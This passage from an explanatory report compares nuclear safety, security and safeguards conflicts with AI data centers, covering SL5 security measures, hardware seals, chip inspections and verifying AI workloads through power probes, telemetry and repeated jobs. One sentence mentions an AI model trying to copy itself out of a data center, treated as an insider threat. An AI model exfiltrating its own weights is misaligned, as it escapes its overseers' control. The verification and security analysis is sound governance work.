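- The vendor should include security and safeguards specialists in its design team and approach the IAEA early.
- If safety concerns keep inspectors out of an area during operation, the designer should provide another way to verify what is there.
- The IAEA should be able to keep its safeguards systems working during abnormal events.
- Security cameras and safeguards cameras should not interfere with each other.
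- Material accounting should still work if fuel fails and staff have to retrieve it.

The position on inaccessible areas would apply to Holtec's spent fuel pool if inspectors could not enter the containment structure. Under this position, inspectors can be kept out for safety reasons, but verification is still required.

The group considers it neither realistic nor necessary for regulators to change the principles by which they assess each discipline. It recommends revising higher-level guidance, training staff and sharing information, which is achievable even where separate authorities handle safety and security. But the group does not say who decides if the safety regulator wants a door unlocked and the security regulator wants it locked.

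The common positions are recommendations and do not rank the disciplines. Under most of the positions on conflicts, vendors or operators should find conflicts early and minimize them.

### Checking changes to an operating plant

A plant keeps changing for decades after any design review. In the United States, operators have to look for new conflicts under NRC's *§ 73.58 Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors* (2009), which is part of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule requires them to:

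1. Assess and manage possible harm to safety and security, including the emergency plan, before they change the plant or its security.
2. Tell the appropriate staff about any potential conflict.
3. Compensate for the conflict or reduce its effects, so that the plant still meets its safety and security requirements.

The rule covers planned work and unexpected repairs. It also applies to new procedures, access restrictions and changes in what operators or guards do.

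Suppose mechanics want to prop open the door of a vital area for two days to run hoses through it. The open door would no longer delay an intruder or stop a fire from spreading. The operator could post a guard at the door and assign a worker to disconnect the hoses if a fire starts. But if the guard came from the response force, the site would have one fewer defender. The rule covers this too, because the guard's new post is a change in security assignments.

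The rule does not cover safeguards. If the mechanics' scaffolding blocked an IAEA camera, § 73.58 would not require anyone to assess the effect or tell the inspectors, although other obligations might. This omission matters less in the United States, where safeguards are voluntary, than it would in a country that copied the rule. The Forum's position on changes also omits safeguards, but in it the Forum does ask operators to consider beneficial effects as well as harmful ones.

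The rule also applies only to operating reactors, so it does not help find conflicts in a new design. Its 2009 text covers plants licensed under Parts 50 and 52 of the NRC's regulations but does not name Part 53, a newer licensing route. Operators licensed under Part 53 would have the same duty only if an amendment or another requirement imposed it.

### Secret threats and late safeguards information

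A vendor may have to design a plant's security without knowing the official threat. Neither Holtec nor GE Vernova Hitachi had access to Britain's design basis threat, so both used a substitute. Holtec based its substitute on public documents from the United States and Australia, which also let it involve specialists who were not cleared to see the British document.

ONR's inspectors compared each vendor's substitute threat with the real British one. They found that Holtec's differed, but not enough to undermine the list of vital areas. ONR still called it a shortfall against its expectations. For the BWRX-300, the inspector thought the real threat would not have changed the results significantly. Both vendors have promised to use the real threat later.

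A substitute for the official threat probably works better for finding vital areas than for designing their protection, because the vital areas depend largely on how the reactor can fail, while protection such as door thickness depends on the attackers' tools. If the real attackers have better tools than the vendor assumed, the vendor may discover this when there is no room for a thicker door. The Forum's working group says developers should receive the official threat, with suitable measures to keep it secret. Where that is impossible, spare space around doors and guard posts would make later changes easier.

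Safeguards information can also arrive late. British regulations require design information for safeguards only when someone decides to build the plant or authorizes its construction. By then, safety and security specialists may have worked on the layout for years. ONR expects vendors to provide a generic version of this information during the design assessment, and both companies did so. GE Vernova Hitachi has also given the IAEA early information about the BWRX-300 planned in Canada.

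### Choosing when a conflict remains

Regulators have no agreed rule for conflicts that designers cannot remove. The IAEA's safety advisers favor minimizing the overall risk to the public. WENRA's advice on failed locks and the IAEA's 2024 advice on preserving evidence put safety first.

The two approaches can give different answers about the same lock. In an invented example, an accident that requires someone to enter a pump room happens once in 10,000 years. In one such accident in 100, the lock delays the operator long enough to cause a release. The lock therefore adds an annual risk of

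*1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000*

The lock also stops half of the attacks that would otherwise cause a release of the same size. It lowers the total risk if

*attacks per year × 1/2 > 1/1,000,000*

which means more than one attack in 500,000 years. Under a strict safety-first rule, the designer would reject the lock however likely an attack was.

Minimizing total risk makes more sense for a decision like this, since a release harms people just as much whether an accident or an attacker causes it. The designer only needs to judge whether attacks are likely to be more frequent than the break-even rate, not estimate their exact frequency. The other numbers can be just as doubtful. The Forum's working group warns that new small reactors may lack reliable data for risk-based decisions. An attacker who finds one door locked may also try another.

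A safety-first rule is more useful in an emergency, when nobody has time to calculate. It is also easier to explain to guards and operators. But applying it strictly to design would rule out most locks, because almost any lock could delay someone.

A better design can make the choice easier. Suppose an emergency key reduces the chance of a harmful delay from one in 100 to one in 1,000 without making the lock easier to attack. The lock then adds an accident risk of only one in ten million per year, and it is worthwhile if attacks occur more than once in five million years. Supporters of both approaches would find this version easier to accept.

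Neither approach works for safeguards. A state that removes plutonium may not release any radiation, so a calculation of radiation risk assigns no value to a camera that would detect the removal. But a low score in such a calculation does not excuse a state from its safeguards obligations. A sensible rule would let safety determine how inspectors verify the material, but not whether they can. The Forum's position on inaccessible areas is already a step toward such a rule.

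### Whether early review prevents retrofits

The case for early review rests mostly on expert judgement and the cost of past mistakes. ONR warns that if the BWRX-300's vendor waits for a British site before resolving the remaining issues, the design may be too mature to change without significant cost and delay. ONR gives Holtec a similar warning in its summary of the Holtec review. Both warnings are reasonable, but ONR does not support them with figures on the retrofits that early review has avoided.

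Late discovery was expensive at the plant where workers had to add several hundred metres of tamper-indicating conduit, but reviewers might not have found the problem any earlier. An ONR or CNSC team that samples a design at a high level could easily miss the route of a sensor cable, which may not be on the drawings yet.

Researchers could look for better evidence by comparing late design changes at Hinkley Point C in England with those at plants of the same type in other countries. EDF is building Hinkley Point C with a reactor type that completed Britain's assessment in 2012. Differences in national rules would complicate the comparison, and it would provide little evidence about safeguards, which became ONR's responsibility only after that assessment.

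The Holtec review gives some evidence about how early changes happen. Holtec's security team influenced the location of the spent fuel pool and control room during concept design. During ONR's review, Holtec identified further security options, many of them for stopping vehicles. It planned to propose these to its design managers, but had no definite plan to include them in the reference design before the review ended.

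## People, doors and sealed hardware in AI data centers

The owner of an AI data center may face demands for safety, security and verification much like those on a nuclear plant. Safety here means protecting people and equipment from fire, electrical faults and cooling failures. Security means protecting the chips and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) from theft and sabotage. Verification, the counterpart of safeguards, means letting an outside party check how many chips the owner has and how it uses them.

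No agency has the IAEA's role for AI. The nearest equivalent is US export control, where officials want to know whether advanced chips are still where the buyer promised to keep them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ways to check this and suggests that the same methods could later support international AI agreements.

"AI safety" usually refers to whether a model behaves as its developers intend, which is independent of whether the building is safe. The two subjects overlap where a model might try to copy itself out of the building. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats such a model as a kind of insider threat, which makes it a security problem.

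Data centers differ from nuclear plants in two ways that affect how far the nuclear lessons apply. First, a fire in a data center endangers the people inside, the firefighters and perhaps the neighbors, but it can't contaminate a region for decades. Second, a thief can copy model weights without removing them, so a stock-take, which can reveal missing plutonium, can't reveal the theft. Accounting works much better for chips, because they are separate objects with serial numbers.

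### What the highest security levels require

The research organization RAND set out five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The fifth, SL5, should stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. From the third level up, the measures affect how people move through the building.

| Level | Doors and guards | People | Devices and data |
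|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | At least two locked entryways or staffed checkpoints between any public space and the machines | Frequent sweeps for intruders, for example every hour | Regular sweeps for unauthorized devices, for example every month |
| SL4 | Guards and electronic systems on every route, so that even two people together need further approval | No third parties | No phones, laptops or memory sticks nearby |
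| SL5 | Several armed guards at all times | Nobody works on the system alone | Frequent searches of the equipment for drill holes and replaced cables, and at most 50 gigabytes a month leaving the isolated network |

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 currently impossible, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that owners could build SL5 facilities with proven technology. The newer design is for inference (running a finished model), with fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. Researchers would find those limits much harder to work with on a training cluster, where they keep changing the code.

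Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. They concentrate on measures that take years to prepare, because owners cannot retrofit them at short notice. Their model for the building is the US standard for rooms that hold classified intelligence. The most sensitive areas, called Red Zones, have these features:

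- The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that also blocks radio signals.
- Every entry and exit has a mantrap with two interlocking doors.
- At least two people with the highest clearance must be present, and one of them must escort any visitor.
- Staff may not bring in wireless devices, and cameras and microphones are banned.
- Guards respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the sensitive material is stored.

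The task force had five technical groups, on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel. It had none on fire safety or outside verification, so the draft may repeat the nuclear industry's mistake of setting one discipline's requirements before consulting specialists in the others. US government guidance is also at an early stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a study of threats and security gaps, is still a public draft.

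In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) used the systems-theory analysis that Sandia applied to nuclear facilities. They started from the losses an owner wants to prevent and removed every process step and feature the data center did not need. The resulting design works intermittently, has no networking, restricts what anyone may bring in and keeps very few people on site.

Comer and Young chose these features for security, but having few people on site should also help safety, since there are fewer to evacuate and search. But nobody may be close enough to smell smoke or notice a dripping pipe, so the owner would need more sensors, and Red Zone rules would require connecting them by cable.

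### Free exits and searches

Fire codes generally require exits that open freely from the inside, so a mantrap on an escape route needs an emergency release. Thiergart and colleagues don't explain how the doors should work in a fire. They allow windows in a Red Zone where safety codes require them, as long as the windows are shielded and do not open. They would probably accept an emergency release too.

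Guards could search people in a fenced area outside, as at a nuclear plant, but the search would work less well because a memory card holding a stolen model gives off no radiation for a monitor to detect. A card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, and a metal detector sensitive enough to find it would also react to zips and belt buckles.

A single card could defeat RAND's monthly limit on outgoing data. For a model of one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes, sending the weights out within the limit would take

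*1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 months*

Someone could carry the card out in a minute during a fire alarm. RAND also advises assuming that a thief would need at most a tenth of the full file, because they could compress the weights or manage with only part of them. Even on that assumption, the card would hold two months' allowance.

Data centers have one advantage over nuclear facilities because model weights, unlike plutonium, can be encrypted. At SL4, RAND wants the weights encrypted with a key that exists only inside a protected part of the chip. If that works, an employee who runs out with a storage drive has stolen nothing useful, and the exit can open freely with little loss of security. The fire alarm could also cut outgoing data links and lock removable drives in place without slowing anyone's escape.

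According to Thiergart and colleagues, the makers of commercial AI chips do not claim to protect against physical attacks, and the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on the computer around them. An owner building a data center today therefore has to rely partly on guards and walls.

Encryption also doesn't protect what people remember. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can pass on some valuable techniques in a brief conversation, or learn them by looking at a screen. A search at the exit can't find techniques that people have memorized, so delaying an evacuation to look for them would be pointless.

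The rule that nobody may be alone also needs an exception for emergencies. If one of two technicians collapses, the other may have to leave to get help, which puts both in breach of the rule. US nuclear operators may suspend security measures in an emergency, and data center owners could write a similar rule. Recording the gap and checking the room afterwards would be better than having someone hesitate to get help.

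### Letting firefighters in

Read literally, RAND's ban on third parties at SL4 would exclude the fire brigade. The draft standard lets visitors in with an escort. But if six firefighters work in three pairs, the owner needs at least three escorts who have the highest clearance and are trained and equipped to enter a burning building, and a site with minimal staff won't have them.

An owner could instead erase the keys that decrypt the weights during a fire. The drives would then hold only encrypted data, so firefighters could go anywhere without an escort. Thiergart and colleagues mention erasing sensitive data as a response to tampering, and doing the same in a fire would extend their idea.

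Erasing the keys has two drawbacks. RAND's SL5 rules forbid any way of recovering a lost key, so the owner must already have another protected copy of the weights at a different site. A saboteur could also shut the model down by triggering the fire alarm. The owner could wait to erase the keys until a second detector confirms the fire or the fire brigade is at the gate, but the decision must not delay the crew.

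At SL5, RAND also wants security to take strong priority over keeping the system running. For example, staff may not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. That is reasonable when an outage only costs money. RAND's 2026 report also recommends emergency services as users of its secure data centers, and for them the rule is harder to accept because an outage could lead to deaths. In either case, the rule concerns the computers and should not apply to smoke detectors, pumps or exits.

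The fire protection system must pass through the security perimeter. Some data centers put out fires with gas, which works best in a tightly sealed room, so the continuous walls of a Red Zone should help. But people may have to leave before the gas is released, and the sudden rise in pressure may require a vent, which is another opening to shield. Thiergart and colleagues require pipes and ducts to preserve the perimeter, and they list shared power, cooling and fire suppression between Red Zones as an unsettled question.

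### How often repairs would break the seals

Seals and locked enclosures help both security and verification. They can stop a thief from attaching a probe to a chip, and can show an inspector that nobody has removed the chip or disabled a monitoring device. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls tamper protection essential for every component that such monitoring relies on. One design derives an encryption key from physical measurements of the enclosure, so damaging the enclosure destroys the key.

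AI chips break, and a single chip can give off more than a kilowatt of heat, which air or liquid has to carry out of the enclosure. For computers that handle the most sensitive weights, Thiergart and colleagues require shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Every cooling pipe and air vent is a possible gap in that shield.

Published failure rates differ widely because they measure different things. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips most used for AI), a figure that *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) repeats. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for a later training job on about 32,000 GPUs, with 78 percent of them due to hardware.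 *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a hardware failure rate of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, where many of the failures needed repair by the vendor.

The rate is much lower, about 0.45 percent a year, if only GPUs that staff physically replaced are counted. Avellar and Grunewald take this figure from a study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing center. The estimate is rough because it amounts to only about five GPUs a year.

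None of these sources calculates how often repairs would break seals. Suppose that a cluster has 32,000 GPUs, with eight in each server and four servers in each rack, which makes 4,000 servers and 1,000 racks. At the lowest rate, staff would replace

*32,000 × 0.0045 = 144*

GPUs a year. If IBM's rates apply to servers and every failure means opening one, the number is far higher:

*4,000 × 0.02 × 12 = 960 and 4,000 × 0.05 × 12 = 2,400*

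| What breaks a seal | Seals broken per year | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a GPU | 144 | One every two and a half days |
| Server failures at 2 percent a month | 960 | Between two and three a day |
| Server failures at 5 percent a month | 2,400 | Six or seven a day |
| Every hardware interruption at Meta's later rate | About 2,600 | About seven a day |

The rate in the first row is probably too low because it leaves out failed cables, drives and power supplies. The rate in the last row is probably too high because a restart clears many faults. Larger clusters may also have more failures per GPU. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, nearly three times as often as the per-GPU rate from their smaller job would predict. Even at the lowest rate in the table, an inspector who had to attend every repair would be at the site two or three times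 a week.

The position of the seal determines how much an inspector must recheck. A broken seal on a rack puts 32 GPUs in doubt, while one on a server affects only eight. With 2,400 openings a year, sealing racks would mean

*2,400 × 32 = 76,800*

The GPU checks would amount to more than two complete inspections of the cluster. Sealing servers would reduce the number of checks to 19,200. Sealing each GPU would be better still, because staff could replace a failed GPU without breaking any other seal. But GPU seals would not protect the cables between GPUs, from which a thief might read data.

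### Designing around the repairs

Owners could leave failed servers in place and replace them all at a scheduled visit. If inspectors came every three months, the cluster would need enough spare servers to cover the failures in between. At the lowest failure rate, it would need about 36 spares, or 1 percent of the cluster. At IBM's highest rate, it would need 600, or 15 percent, which would be very expensive. Anyone planning to seal hardware should therefore first find out how many failures require opening a server.

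Software can make it easier for an owner to postpone repairs until an inspector is there. Many training systems stop completely when one GPU fails. To save computing time, Salpekar and colleagues divided theirs into groups, so that a failure takes only one group offline while the rest continue. With about 100,000 GPUs, this reduced the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three and raised productive time from 44 to 80 percent.

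Waiting for an inspector may also add less delay than expected, because owners already wait for vendors. On a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips described in *SIGMA* (2025), repair times depended mainly on the schedule of the outside company that serviced the chips. The inspector could come on the same day as the technician. But at SL4 and above, the owner would have to train its own staff to do the vendor's work, or move the server out of the protected area before the vendor works on it.

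Cooling faults caused only 2 of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues list, so repairing them would seldom require breaking a seal, but a coolant leak cannot wait three months. Designers could put valves, hose connections and pumps outside the sealed part, much as safeguards engineers avoid sealing equipment that an operator needs in an emergency. Storage drives and network equipment caused about 10 percent of the interruptions. An inspector who only counts GPUs would not mind leaving this equipment outside the seal, but the owner's security staff would, because the equipment stores and carries the data.

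Two layers of physical protection could satisfy both the inspector and the owner. The inspector would seal a small enclosure around the GPUs, and the owner would lock the whole rack. Staff could then replace a drive or a cable without breaking the inspector's seal.

Sealed racks would also make firefighting harder, because the enclosure keeps gas or water away from a fire inside. Each rack would need its own smoke detector and a way to let the gas or water in. Firefighters usually want the power off, which would disable any tamper sensor without a battery, but batteries add their own fire risk. A seal that needs no power would keep working after the shutdown, but the heat might destroy it. After a serious fire, inspectors would probably have to recount the hardware.

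RAND lists discarded storage devices as an easy source of secrets, so security staff will want to destroy any failed part that has held weights. But an inspector needs proof that a missing GPU was destroyed and not moved to another data center. The owner could keep failed GPUs in a sealed cage until the next visit and destroy them while the inspector watches. At 144 failed GPUs a year, a cage the size of a large cupboard would be big enough.

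### What an inspector could count or photograph

Avellar and Grunewald propose a procedure in which the company first sends a map of its racks and a list of serial numbers. Inspectors then check a random sample of chips on site, photograph them with a record of the time and place, and copy the matching inventory records. Some owners already keep suitable lists, because data centers in one US licensing program must maintain inventory logs and report twice a year.

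Serial numbers alone are weak evidence. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used non-working copies of servers with replacement labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of everyone present and testing whether the equipment works. Inspectors could also verify a powered-on chip's identity using a cryptographic key, which is much harder to fake than a sticker.

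The use of whole dummy servers affects how many an inspector must check. Suppose that 1 percent of the 4,000 servers in the example are fake. An inspector who checks all eight GPUs in 38 random servers has looked at 304 GPUs, which sounds thorough, but the chance of finding a fake server is only

*1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.32*

Raising this to 95 percent requires checking about 300 servers, which takes 25 hours at five minutes each. Reading one label and testing one GPU in each of many servers is therefore a better use of time than examining a few servers completely.

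Inspecting a known site also reveals nothing about an undeclared one. Avellar and Grunewald draw this lesson from the IAEA, whose early focus on declared facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program.

The inspection methods conflict directly with the draft SL5 standard, although neither document discusses the other's requirements. The third column below lists possible solutions inferred from nuclear practice. Nobody appears to have tested them in a data center.

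| Proposed check | Conflict with high security | Possible solution |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph chips and records | The site bans cameras | Use a camera that both sides have examined and that never leaves |
| Record the location of each photograph | Shielding blocks satellite signals | Include a numbered seal on the wall in the picture |
| Watch a live video tour | The isolated network has no outside connection | Send an inspector instead |
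| Test whether a server works | A test device could copy data or plant malware | Have the owner's staff run a test that the inspector chooses |
| Have the owner ship a chip to a US embassy within 24 to 48 hours | The chip may hold traces of secret data, and removing it breaks a seal | Examine it in a separate room on the site |

Three hundred photographs of 5 megabytes each would take up 1.5 gigabytes, only 3 percent of RAND's monthly data limit. But someone could hide other data in them, so the owner would want to examine the files before they leave the site, and the inspector would want proof that the owner had not altered them. The two could review the images together and sign the final set.

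Avellar and Grunewald regard video as cheaper and less intrusive than a visit but easier to fake, particularly now that AI can generate convincing footage in real time. Video is therefore a reasonable first check at an ordinary data center. At an SL5 site, a visit is the better first check, because an outgoing video link endangers the model weights more than an escorted person without a phone does.

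Owners have reason to worry about what an inspector sees. A screen could reveal a training method, as RAND's report on algorithmic insights warns. A competitor could also work out how large a model the owner is training from the number of chips and the way they are cabled together. Under an international agreement, the inspector might come from a country whose spies the building was designed to keep out. Managed access, with screens and papers covered as at a nuclear site, would suit a data center well because the serial numbers are on the hardware and the inspector doesn't need to see a researcher's desk.

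The inspector might also have to check the owner's security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that protection against chip theft may be easy to confirm, but that protection of the weights may be harder. A thorough check would show the inspector where the defenses are weak. The owner's searches for drill holes and replaced cables could supply some of the evidence, but because the owner is the party under inspection, the inspector would need to repeat a random sample of those searches.

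Many of these problems are smallest before the data center opens. Once the racks are full but before the model weights arrive, an inspector can open servers, count chips, take photographs and attach seals without seeing anything secret, except perhaps the layout. This is like measuring nuclear fuel before the vessel is closed. Later visits could concentrate on the seals and on replacement chips, which the inspector could check in a delivery room outside the Red Zone. The owner has to plan that room early, with a door wide enough for a server rack and no view of the machines.

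## Verifying AI computation without exposing secrets

An inspector who has counted the GPUs in a data center and sealed their racks still doesn't know what the chips compute. A verifier, meaning the outside party that checks an agreement, might want to know:

- how many chips are running;
- whether they are training a model or serving a finished one to users;
- whether the job that the operator declared is the job that ran.

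The questions get harder in that order, and answering the later ones requires evidence that is more likely to expose the operator's secrets. An electricity meter can show that a building is busy without revealing anything about the model inside. But to confirm that a particular training run took place as declared, somebody has to examine the program, the data or the weights.

### The proposed channels

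| Channel | What goes in | What comes out | Who could falsify it | What it could leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter | Current drawn by a chip, rack or building | Whether chips are busy, and often whether they are training | Anyone who can reach the meter or its cable | Working hours and, in fine detail, the model's design |
| Cooling sensors | Water flow and temperature | Total heat | Anyone who can reach the pipes | Little beyond total activity |
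| Network taps | Random samples of data entering or leaving the chips | Evidence of which programs and data they used | Anyone who controls the taps or the cabling | Weights, code and users' text |
| Records on the chip | Counts of operations | A running total | The chip's maker, or whoever controls its internal software | Very little, if it is only a count |
| Re-running samples | The declared program, data and weights | Whether the declared result is genuine | Whoever controls the computer that repeats the work | Everything in the sample |

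Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so cooling readings can be used to check a power reading. Water that flows at one litre per second and warms by 10 degrees Celsius carries away about 42 kilowatts, roughly the heat output of a rack of 32 modern GPUs. If the power meter shows only 30 kilowatts, the rack probably draws power from a supply that the meter doesn't measure. Water temperature changes too slowly to show a task that lasts a few seconds.

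In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues sketch a network tap that logs random samples of everything entering or leaving the AI chips, including the small programs they run. Tapping the link between a chip and its memory would be very difficult, partly because the data flow at terabytes per second. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes per second and have more open designs, but less of the computation is visible there. Even one such link could carry

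*100 × 86,400 = 8,640,000 gigabytes*

a day. A tap that kept one second in 10,000 would still store 864 gigabytes a day, some of it secret. The verifier would also have to confirm that no significant amount of data travels by a route without a tap.

A record on the chip can be much smaller. Baker and his co-authors suggest storing a count in tiny fuses. Nobody can restore a blown fuse, so the count can only rise. But chips would need tamper-resistant circuits and trustworthy monitoring software to report such figures to a verifier. These do not exist yet, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*.

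### What a current probe can recognize

Most recent experiments measure power use, because a verifier can do this from outside the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran one of 17 language models or did one of 25 other tasks. A program then sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, and was right 97 percent of the time, even for models it had not seen before.

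The main sign of training is the step in which the chip updates the model's weights, which a chip that is only serving a finished model never does. During that step the chip mostly moves data to and from memory, so it briefly draws less current.

Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current 10 million times a second, but accuracy hardly fell when they kept only one measurement in 256. A meter taking about 39,000 measurements a second might therefore be enough. It would cost less and probably leak less information. Leakage matters because, as Gargiulo and Kulp note, other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and even its weights.

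Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe to check whether a chip was doing its declared work, without trying to identify any other work. The verifier first records the permitted tasks on the operator's own chip, and the monitor then flags anything that differs from this recording. The verifier therefore doesn't need to predict what forbidden work would look like.

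Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of electrical current data from one H200 GPU. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training. On the test day, it ran continuously and detected all 188 stretches of undeclared training, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That rate would be far too high for a large site with a separate monitor on every chip. With 32,000 GPUs, the verifier should expect

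*32,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 3,600*

false alarms an hour, or one every second. A single alarm is too little evidence to establish a rate, and the chip was idle for all but half an hour of the 8.8 hours, so the rate on busy chips could be higher or lower. A verifier could probably ignore alarms from single chips and investigate only when many chips raise one together, since a large training run keeps thousands of them working in step. Nobody has tested this yet. Kimpson used one GPU and a model of 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

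Inspectors would need to record the reference over several days. When Kimpson made a short reference from a single session, it wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. If inspectors forget to include a permitted task, the monitor raises an alarm nearly all the time that the task runs, so they would at least notice the mistake. A reference that contains forbidden work is more dangerous, because the monitor then accepts that work without raising an alarm. Inspectors therefore have to witness the recording, and later run some known training to check that the alarm still sounds.

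Kimpson compares the reference to the template in warhead verification, a measurement of a known warhead that inspectors compare other warheads against. There too, the hard part is showing that the first warhead was genuine. Kimpson also compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but does not prove a violation. The alarm might have gone off because an operator ran a harmless program and forgot to declare it.

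### How much work a power reading leaves open

Power readings are much better at showing what kind of work a chip does than how much. Kimpson, Baker and Graham start from the energy a chip uses:

*energy = number of operations × energy per operation + overhead*

The verifier can measure the total energy but not the terms on the right. In tests on an Nvidia A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on how the chip represents numbers. Even with the usual 16-bit numbers, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. Two workloads with the same meter reading could therefore differ almost twofold in their number of operations.

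They used such measurements to calculate the largest amount of undeclared work that a verifier could not rule out, as a fraction of what the chip can do in the same time.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Undeclared work it cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| The power reading and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Also the cost of the declared work, from repeating it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
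| Also that undeclared work costs at least as much energy as two measured pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip was already warmed up and in use | 0.059 |

The first figure is above 1 because undeclared work might use a simpler number format, which runs faster. All the figures are worst cases. The true limits may be lower, although an experiment confirmed that the first is at least 0.41. The later rows depend on knowing the chip's clock speed, which no verifier can yet observe reliably. If the clock speed is unknown, repeating the declared work leaves the figure at about 1.

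Even the best figure may not be good enough. Kimpson and colleagues have not shown that it holds for a cluster of 100,000 chips, but if it did, the unexplained remainder would equal the output of 5,900 chips. Inspectors have the same difficulty accounting for plutonium at Rokkasho.

A single meter on a building's power supply would be cheaper than a probe on every GPU and would reveal less about each one. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same three researchers, looked for the regular rhythm of one dominant training run among smaller jobs, but used simulated power readings because no real ones were available to them. A data center owner could help settle whether the method works by publishing a few weeks of measurements.

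### Repeating a sample of the declared work

A verifier can check a declared job by running part of it again:

1. The operator stores the program, inputs, weights and results, and gives the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of each. It can't alter them afterwards without changing the fingerprints.
2. The verifier picks some jobs at random.
3. A computer that both sides trust repeats those jobs and compares the results.

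For a training run, the operator could save the weights at intervals, and the verifier could repeat the stretch between two saved versions.

The cost can be low. Suppose an operator declares a million jobs of equal size and 1,000 of the declarations are false. If the verifier repeats 3,000 jobs, the chance of finding at least one false declaration is

*1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95*

The repeated jobs use 0.3 percent as much computing as the originals. Storing the records and protecting the trusted computer would require additional resources.

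Rerunning a computation may not give exactly the same result, even if the operator reported it honestly, because computers round their numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. For example, with three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order on each run. In a language model, a tiny difference can change one word of the output, which can then change every word after it.

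*DiFR* (2025) deals with this by repeating inference with the same random numbers that the original run used to choose its words. Most remaining differences should then come from rounding, and a larger difference suggests that the operator used another model or other settings. The method detected subtle errors in a provider's model configuration. *DiFR* did not test it with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a faster procedure draft several words at a time.

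*LLM-42* (2026) addresses the cause instead. A server using this method generates text normally, checks whether the result is repeatable, and redoes any part that isn't. Operators can limit the method to tasks that need exact repetition, such as audits.

Repeating a job shows that the declared work was genuine, but not that the chips did nothing else. Power readings put an upper bound on the total computation, but don't confirm that any particular job ran, so the two methods are much more useful together, as the table of undeclared work suggests.

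### The operator's telemetry and the nuclear rules

GPUs already report their own power use, temperature and clock speed. These readings, called telemetry, are the easiest evidence to collect, and collecting them barely slows the chip. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari used them to distinguish 93 training jobs from 40 inference jobs and 19 other programs. Kimpson reports that they were 98 percent accurate across nine types of GPU. Another method, which reads more detailed counters, identified inference jobs with 87 to 93 percent accuracy but had an overhead of 1,200 to 5,300 percent. If that is all running time, a one-minute job would take between 13 and 54 minutes.

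Telemetry complies poorly with the rules that the nuclear inspectorates developed for shared instruments. The first rule is that the operator must not be able to open or alter the instrument alone, but with telemetry the operator's own software reads the chip's sensors and reports the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that this software could send made-up readings or replay old ones.

The second rule is to authenticate readings at the source. A chip could sign each reading with a secret key, but if the operator's software falsified the reading before the chip signed it, the signature would still be valid, as with the weighing terminal at Springfields.

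Under the third rule, the operator must declare its figures before it sees the inspectors' measurement. An operator that supplies the telemetry always sees the data first, so it could write a declaration to match.

A verifier-owned current probe in a tamper-indicating enclosure would satisfy the first two rules. It would only partly satisfy the third, because an operator can clamp its own probe around the same cable and learn roughly what the verifier sees. Having the operator declare first gives more protection when the verifier repeats jobs, because the operator can't know which jobs the verifier will pick.

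Telemetry is still worth collecting. Like a nuclear plant's security video, it is most useful when it contradicts the declaration. If a company's own figures show training on chips it declared idle, the verifier has a good reason to investigate.

Outside probes place greater demands on staffing than on equipment. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that someone from the regulator would probably have to monitor the site continuously. That is easier to arrange for a few very large data centers than for hundreds of small ones.

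### Releasing only the agreed answer

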